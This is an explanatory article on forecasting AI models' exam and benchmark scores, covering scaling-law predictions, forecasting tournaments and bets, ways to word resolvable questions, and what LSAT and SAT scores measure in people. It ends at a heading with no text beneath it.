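OpenAI published two predictions of this kind for GPT-4. One was for the model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. OpenAI fitted this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the smaller models. Because b is negative, the term aC^b shrinks as compute grows. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much compute would cut aC^b by about 37%. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

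OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction proved very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It chose loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures, but a loss on code can't be converted into a number of correct LSAT answers.

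The other prediction was closer to an exam score. It concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs, and used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, P is a set of problems, and E_P means the average over that set. C is again training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side falls towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%.

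OpenAI recorded these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so the method works only on problems that the small models occasionally solve.

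Even a perfect prediction of the average log pass rate would not determine the ordinary score. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first would score 50% on average and the second 30%.

The GPT-4 Technical Report does not predict any exam score in advance. It also acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task of judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

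### Why exam scores are harder to predict

Multiple-choice marking hides partial progress. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 3%. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, and an even larger one gives them 20% and 15%. The right answer's probability rises each time, but if each model picks the answer it gives the higher probability, the marks are 0, 0 and 1.

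Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That figure fell to 40% when the researchers used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a model will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter on its exams, so the steps from probability to score were different, but each question still earned full marks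 or nothing.

Short exams also add noise. For a model that averages 60%, luck typically moves the score by about five percentage points on a 100-question exam and ten on a 25-question exam.

Pass marks turn gradual gains in accuracy into sudden gains in the chance of passing. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, and a model answers each question correctly with the same probability p, independently. Its chance of passing is the sum, for i from 60 to 100, of the probability of getting exactly i answers right, which is (100 choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(100 − i).

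| Accuracy per question | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 18% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 65% | 87% |
| 70% | 99% |

Accuracy rises by 20 points, and the model goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to pass. If a forecaster predicts 60% accuracy but could be wrong by five points either way, the chance of passing could be anywhere from 18% to 87%. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam and GPT-4 passed it, so a record of passes and failures would show a sudden improvement but not how much the score rose.

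### How large the errors are

Researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores, though none of the studies below forecasts an LSAT or bar exam result. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves relating training compute to the scores of public models from different families, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). An S-shape suits exam scores, which start near the guessing rate and cannot exceed 100%. The drawback of relying on compute is that two developers can get quite different results from the same amount.

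In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. MMLU scores rose in both experimental set-ups they compared, but the curves had different shapes.

Later work has been more successful. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that many earlier attempts failed because they worked in two steps, predicting an intermediate measure such as loss from compute and then a score from that measure, so the errors compounded. They instead predicted the score directly from compute, C, with −log Q = A/C^α. Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that guessing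 counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They tested the curve on models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used to fit it.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model predicted each next token in expert solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign increasing probability to the expert's steps, so this measure picks up progress that right-or-wrong marking misses. They predicted the final scores of one model with seven billion parameters when it had used about one eighteenth of its training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens.

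| Study | Method | Benchmarks | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | 12 | 2.0 |
| Patel and colleagues | Compute | 10 | 5.5 |
| Patel and colleagues | Loss on web text | 10 | 5.9 |
| Patel and colleagues | Expert solutions | 10 | 2.4 |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Logistic (S-shaped) curve | 66 | 3.6 |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Neural network | 66 | 2.0 |

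Differences between studies in this table are weak evidence of which method is best, because the studies used different benchmarks and predicted over different distances. Some individual predictions also had large errors that the averages don't show. Krajewski and colleagues were off by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The expert-solution method was off by 6.9 points on a science benchmark where the compute curve was almost exactly right. Methods that need a model's early scores can't help a developer who has not yet started training.

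Predictions get less accurate as the gap in compute between the smaller models and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a formula like OpenAI's on GSM8K, using a family of public models. With one attempt per problem, predictions for the largest model were reliable only when the curve included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. The error then levelled off at roughly 10% of the negative log pass rate. For a model that solves 20% of the problems, that means a forecast of about 17% or 23%. OpenAI's HumanEval prediction covered a gap ten times wider, perhaps because OpenAI had designed its training methods to scale predictably and left out the hardest problems.

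Poorly tuned small models can also make a forecast inaccurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size produced no usable curve, but trying 256 produced an accurate one.

### Predicting one score from others

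Outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used, but they can see a model's other scores. Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 public models on common benchmarks, including MMLU, and found that three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within each model family, these measures rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

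In a separate test on chat models, the researchers used the same approach to predict GPT-4's results as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. They found that the curve fitted to weaker models predicted these results accurately. They report mean squared errors, which can't be compared directly with the averages in the table above.

This approach could in principle turn MMLU and mathematics results into a forecast of an LSAT score. But it requires the new model's other scores, so a forecaster has to predict those first if the model hasn't been trained yet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, offers a way to do that by placing many benchmarks on a single scale. Models' estimated ability on that scale has risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method uses no data on dates or compute. A forecaster can extend that line even after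 individual benchmarks become too easy.

### How reasoning training weakened compute forecasts

A compute curve works only if the relationship between compute and ability stays much the same for the next model. Reasoning training changed that relationship. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored several times higher than GPT-4o. If the two models had similar pretraining, as Epoch AI assumed in its comparison, a curve based on pretraining compute would predict about the same score for both.

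The extra training can take little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Adding 3.75% to C in the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, with α = 0.3, would raise a predicted score of 50% to only about 50.4%. Developers then used much more compute for this stage, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. A forecaster now has to estimate that compute separately, along with how long the model will reason during the exam.

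*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a forecast for mathematics can go out of date. It uses thousands of public models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below this ceiling stayed within about two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge. Better training data probably contributed to these gains, as well as reasoning training.

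In experiments with small models on puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with more pretraining stayed ahead of others of the same size after learning from worked solutions, which gave them a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But general measures of pretraining poorly predict which finished reasoning model is best. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 such models by their loss on web text, the correlation between that ranking and the models' ranking on the 2025 AIME was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order.

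Researchers have therefore begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning itself. Khatri and colleagues used this one:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after that much training. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Their main test used new problems from the same collection as the training problems, but scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily. The ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecast based on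 the old method would have been too low.

It can also be hard to tell whether progress is about to level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both this S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits were often almost identical. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics kept close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics tests but were less reliable for coding and planning, and scores on single tests were further from the curves than the average was.

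## Forecasts and bets on exam results, and how they turned out

Scaling curves need results from smaller models, which people outside AI companies often don't have. Many of them have forecast exam scores by judgement instead, sometimes with money at stake. Metaculus combines its users' predictions, Hypermind pays forecasters for accuracy, and Manifold users trade on outcomes in a play currency. Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were too low. Some later ones were too high, partly because of the wording of the rules.

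### Gates's challenge and Caplan's bet

In 2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the AP Biology exam without training on its questions. He thought a pass would be a clear breakthrough because the exam required critical thinking, and he expected OpenAI to need two or three years. It needed only a few months, according to GeekWire. The model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and did very well on the written questions, which an outside expert marked.

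Nobody disputed the result, but Gates had no written rules and no opponent. He was also guessing how far a company had progressed when it was already developing GPT-4 and knew far more about its progress than he did. His surprise is better evidence of how little outsiders knew than of a sudden change in the technology.

ChatGPT earned a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies are overhyped, but Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that AI would soon do much better. Under the terms Caplan set out in *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok,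 who may replace that exam with an earlier one.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100. Only three students had scored higher, and an A started at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He did not concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

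Those numbers are consistent. If a model has the same chance p of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶. With an even mix of As and Bs, p is 0.5 and Barnett wins 11% of the time. If p is 0.9, Barnett wins 89% of the time and Caplan 11%, so the result of one exam had almost exactly reversed the odds.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the midterm, which included the answers. Friends assured him that it had no new training data, and it got another A when he later gave it a new midterm. His marking also involved judgement, and he knew he was reading GPT-4's answers. He gave it only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics, where it misapplied supply and demand, but it would still have got an A with 13 fewer points overall.

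### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician whose group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Hypermind's forecasters competed for $5,000 per question and gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both how far off they were and how unlikely they had considered the actual result.

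When the best MATH score was 6.9%, the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that both results fell in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions. But progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was slower than the forecasters had predicted.

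Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Had it published a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The outcome of a question about a record score on a fixed date can depend heavily on when a company publishes.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. He was 90% confident that the actual MATH score, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no such limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that this score would be higher than the one Minerva reached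 in 2022.

AI researchers would probably have done no better than the forecasters. Steinhardt had found the MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any model. In hindsight, the low starting score was a reason to be very uncertain, because few people had tried to improve it. On LAMBADA, an older test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

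Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's distribution badly missed the MMLU result for the second year in a row. At one point in summer 2022 its median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Two questions are too few to rank forecasters with any confidence.

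### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have come due. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

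| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four.

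The superforecasters may have struggled partly because they were slow to notice recent results. In the tournament's first stage, in summer 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva reached that summer. They raised it after discussion with the experts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the gap does not show that experts are better forecasters in general. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress.

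An earlier tournament had similarly mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had paid Metaculus to run. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their predictions were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Prieto cautions that most of the questions came due before GPT-4's release or soon after it.

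Some longer-range forecasts missed by decades. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from surveys of AI researchers, who expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam contest in 2051. A DeepSeek model with added proof-checking software did so on the December 2025 exam.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on olympiad gold

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve, and looked for a testable prediction they disagreed on. They chose whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). To count, the AI had to exist before the olympiad and work within the contestants' time limits.

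Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so if it happened, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, an update of one bit (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If it did not happen, Christiano would gain a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a higher probability than others do gains much more if it happens than they lose if it doesn't. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so observers could reasonably change their minds by less.

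In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes. Readers of the original post disagreed about whether the announcement already met the terms.

In a second forecast, quoted in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with exceptions for certain combinations of topics. No AI solved it in time, because every model failed problem 6 in 2025. Several systems got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, a year after his deadline, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

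Christiano had doubled his estimate for gold because he thought a lucky set of problems could let a weaker system win it. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad agreed, arguing that equation solvers can handle most geometry problems and that the five easiest problems of 2015 suited computers so well that a specialised program might have scored 35 out of 42. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) made a related complaint about the 2025 paper, which had one hard problem instead of the usual two, so a system could win gold by solving all the others. The bet therefore settled who had the better odds, but was weaker evidence about whether AI could do the hardest olympiad mathematics.

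### When forecasts were too high

After Minerva, forecasters expected MATH scores to keep rising fast. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, with half the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below the lower quartile. A good forecaster should expect a quarter of results to fall below that quartile, so this error was much smaller than the one in 2022.

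The rules may have decided whether the median forecast was too high or too low. The 69.6% came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which also described a method of choosing among many solutions that scored about ten points higher but used training data the rules did not allow. If that method had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, above the median forecast.

Another argument was about whether models could use calculators. In August 2023, soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running Python programs. One reader pointed out that nothing in the Metaculus question ruled this out. Someone replied that the ban on calculators was in a comment from early 2022 on a different Metaculus question about MATH. The ban made sense, because a program makes some contest problems much easier, but forecasters could not be expected to look for it under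 another question.

The question about QuALITY shows a different problem. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022), in *QuALITY*, collected multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They classed a question as hard if at most two of five people could answer it when short of time. Their scoring follows the old SAT, which took off marks for wrong answers:

score = (correct − incorrect/3) / number of questions

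In Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), forecasters predicted the top score by the start of 2025. Their median forecast was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. That matches the top entry on the benchmark's official leaderboard, a GPT-4o system that answered 77.3% of the hard questions correctly and lost a third of a point for each point it missed (77.3 − 22.7/3 = 69.7). A score of 80.6 would have required about 85% correct, so the penalty for wrong answers widened an eight-point gap in accuracy to an eleven-point gap in score.

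The models were probably better than their leaderboard scores. A Stanford team's system with GPT-4 had scored 69.3 in June 2023, and the best score rose by only 0.4 points over the next 15 months, while models improved on almost every other test. Large developers were not submitting entries. The forecasting question measured only the best system entered, so a forecast of how well the best model could read would have been too high.

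Forecasters on one platform overestimated progress on QuALITY, but the Forecasting Research Institute counts it among the benchmarks on which AI did better than participants in its tournament expected. A single platform's median is therefore weak evidence that forecasters as a whole were too optimistic.

The date of a forecast matters just as much. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, opened a question on which the final median forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open until 1 January 2025, but OpenAI had reported that score for o1 in September 2024, so by the end forecasters could mostly rely on a published result. A fair test would use the median from a fixed date, such as two years before the deadline.

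### The SAT question that stayed open

In 2015, long before ChatGPT, a program called GeoS got 49% of the questions on an SAT geometry test right, equivalent to 500 out of 800 and about the average for American students, according to ITPro's *Scientists develop AI system that can take SAT exams*. GeoS combined software for reading diagrams with a geometry solver and could do nothing else.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT exam*, a question with a 2025 deadline, attracted 394 forecasters. As of late December 2024, it had closed with a forecast of 70% (range 62% to 80%) but had not yet been resolved. GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math in March 2023.

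GPT-4 had done well on school mathematics 21 months earlier, so forecasters probably didn't believe there was a 30% chance that no AI could. They may have doubted that a developer's own test would count as a "full" exam, or they may have made their forecasts early and never updated them. In either case, the 70% is not an estimate of ability alone.

Another Metaculus question shows how strict the rules for such a test can be. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* includes SAT mathematics among four requirements. The system must:

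- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was a score of 600 in 2016
- take a full mathematics section from an SAT of about 2015 to 2020
- work only from images of the pages
- have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.

GPT-4's 700 is well above the required score, but OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with images only for diagrams. The limit on SAT papers in the training data is a bigger obstacle, because models have almost certainly read more than ten and outsiders can't check. A model could therefore score a perfect 800 and still not qualify. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, so forecasters also have to predict how those three would read the rules.

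### How to write a question about an exam

Most of these disputes were avoidable. A good question specifies the exam paper, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and who will run the test. Relying on developers to report a score is risky once they lose interest in an exam. The June 2025 MATH part of the Metaculus question closed on time, but in October it still had no result, though one had been due in August.

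Allowing a model several attempts can raise its score by more than a year of progress does. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey question about SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs. OpenAI had reported a score of 71.7% for o3 before the model's release, but AI Digest didn't count that score because it treated it as the best of five attempts. A working programmer usually can't submit five fixes and have someone pick the one that passes the hidden tests.

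Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* avoided several of these problems. It concerned an exam that had not yet been written, and its rules set the same time limit for the AI as for the contestants and required a reliable report within a month of the contest. On the older Manifold market, Christiano had also specified that people could help by translating a problem into a formal language for a proof-checking program, but only if the translation would not help a human contestant.

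Readers objected to another wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, because a model might already have seen the problems. Using a newly written exam also addresses this objection.

The threshold should leave room for doubt. The best models now get full marks on the AIME, so a question about whether one will do so again has an obvious answer. A useful question for 2027 might be:

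*Will any model with at most four billion parameters and downloadable weights answer at least 24 of the 30 problems on the two 2028 AIME papers correctly, averaged over four attempts without tools, if its weights were public before the first paper and MathArena publishes the result within 60 days?*

The question should also include a fallback in case MathArena doesn't test such a model, such as the author running the test with published settings.

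*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and recording who was accurate. Questions that resolve sooner give forecasters more feedback and leave less time for an exam to change or for developers to stop using it. But these questions can't show who is good at forecasting ten years ahead. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks.

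### What forecasters predict instead

By the end of 2024, forecasters had largely moved to tests of work that AI systems do over many steps. AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them recruited online and with an interest in AI, to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their medians with the results:

| Test | What it involves | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
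|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1.)

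These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, although respondents had some help on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. Respondents were far less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

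Four of the survey's questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its rating system and dropped the persuasion category, so the question about persuasion could not be answered.

A single benchmark cannot measure further progress once models reach the top score, so forecasters increasingly use measures that can. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so harder benchmarks can be added when old ones become too easy. A forecast for the index also implies scores on the individual benchmarks. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast both the index and FrontierMath scores, and estimated that an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems.

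The best score was then 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what that trend implied. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, so progress had exceeded the trend several weeks before the end of the year. Unlike an LSAT score, a score of 174 doesn't correspond to a human percentile and has no meaning outside the index.

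The evaluation organisation METR uses a scale that is easier to understand, called the 50% time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks in METR's set that take a skilled person five hours. This does not mean that the model itself works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

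In January 2026 the longest time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double about every five months. By early March she thought her prediction was clearly too low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

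Because METR changed the tasks, the 27-hour result is not directly comparable with Cotra's forecast, though the two numbers look close. Cotra had expected the change, since the old set had too few long tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. Each further doubling requires tasks that take people twice as long, and METR has to find skilled people to complete them. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* argues that every measure tied to human performance, from the SAT to METR's, will eventually reach this limit. It suggests looking instead for problems that no person has solved but whose answers are easy to check.

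## What an exam score measures in people and in models

Law schools ask for LSAT scores because they help predict grades. Predictive validity is how strongly a score is related to a later outcome. Construct validity, a broader concept, is whether an exam measures the ability it is meant to measure. A forecaster who infers legal ability from a model's LSAT score relies on both, and most of the evidence for either comes from human test-takers.

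### The LSAT and law school grades

LSAC regularly compares students' LSAT scores with their average grades in the first year of law school. Its *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) covers 154 schools and about 70,000 students, mostly from the classes that entered in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The correlation averaged 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.61 across schools. Undergraduate grades had a lower average correlation with first-year grades, 0.24. Combining LSAT scores with undergraduate grades raised the correlation to 0.50.

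These figures understate how well the LSAT predicts grades, because they cover only people whom a law school admitted. Suppose a school takes almost nobody who scored below 165 or above 171. Its students' scores hardly differ, so they can't account for much of the difference in grades. Applicants with 145 might have done far worse, but they never got the chance to earn grades there. Statisticians call this range restriction. A simple correction for it is:

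r_applicants = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, and u is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of admitted students' scores. If applicants' scores are 1.6 times as spread out, a correlation of 0.42 becomes about 0.60. That is also LSAC's average estimate for applicants, though LSAC's correction takes undergraduate grades into account as well.

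Admissions decisions also distort the correlation between the two predictors, LSAT scores and undergraduate grades. LSAC estimates it at 0.25 among applicants, but it is −0.05 among admitted students, probably because schools accept some applicants who are weak on one measure but strong on the other, and reject those who are weak on both.

Even with a correlation of 0.60, knowing an applicant's score reduces the typical error in predicting their grades by only about 20%, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. At most schools, the average of a student's LSAT scores predicts grades slightly better than their highest score does. The highest of several scores is partly luck, as is the best of several runs by a model.

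LSAC has an interest in these results because it sells the test. AccessLex, a non-profit organisation that studies legal education, found a weaker link between LSAT scores and bar exam results. Its *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* reports some relationship between the two at only five of 19 schools. By the second year, law school grades were usually the better predictor. Here too, range restriction could explain why some of the schools showed no relationship.

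### The SAT and college grades

College Board's *Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study* describes a larger study of first-year grades and retention, covering more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. For students who entered in 2018, the College Board found that SAT scores continued to predict cumulative grades through the fourth year. That sample excluded students who had dropped out earlier, which is another form of range restriction. College Board's *SAT Validity* reports that the digital SAT predicts college grades as well as the paper version did and adds information beyond high school grades.

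How much a test score adds to high school grades as a predictor depends on the college. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) found that at Ivy League and similarly selective colleges, students with perfect high school grades of 4.0 earned first-year college grades less than 0.1 points higher than students with 3.2, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation. Test scores were much more informative about first-year grades. But in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, Joyce, Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026) studied students who entered a large urban public system from 2010 to 2019 and concluded that high school grades were still the most reliable predictor of who would finish a degree.

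The two studies don't contradict each other, because they looked at very different kinds of colleges. They suggest that the value of an SAT score depends on who took the test and where they went to college. If it varies this much between groups of American students, it may also differ for language models.

### The bar exam and legal practice

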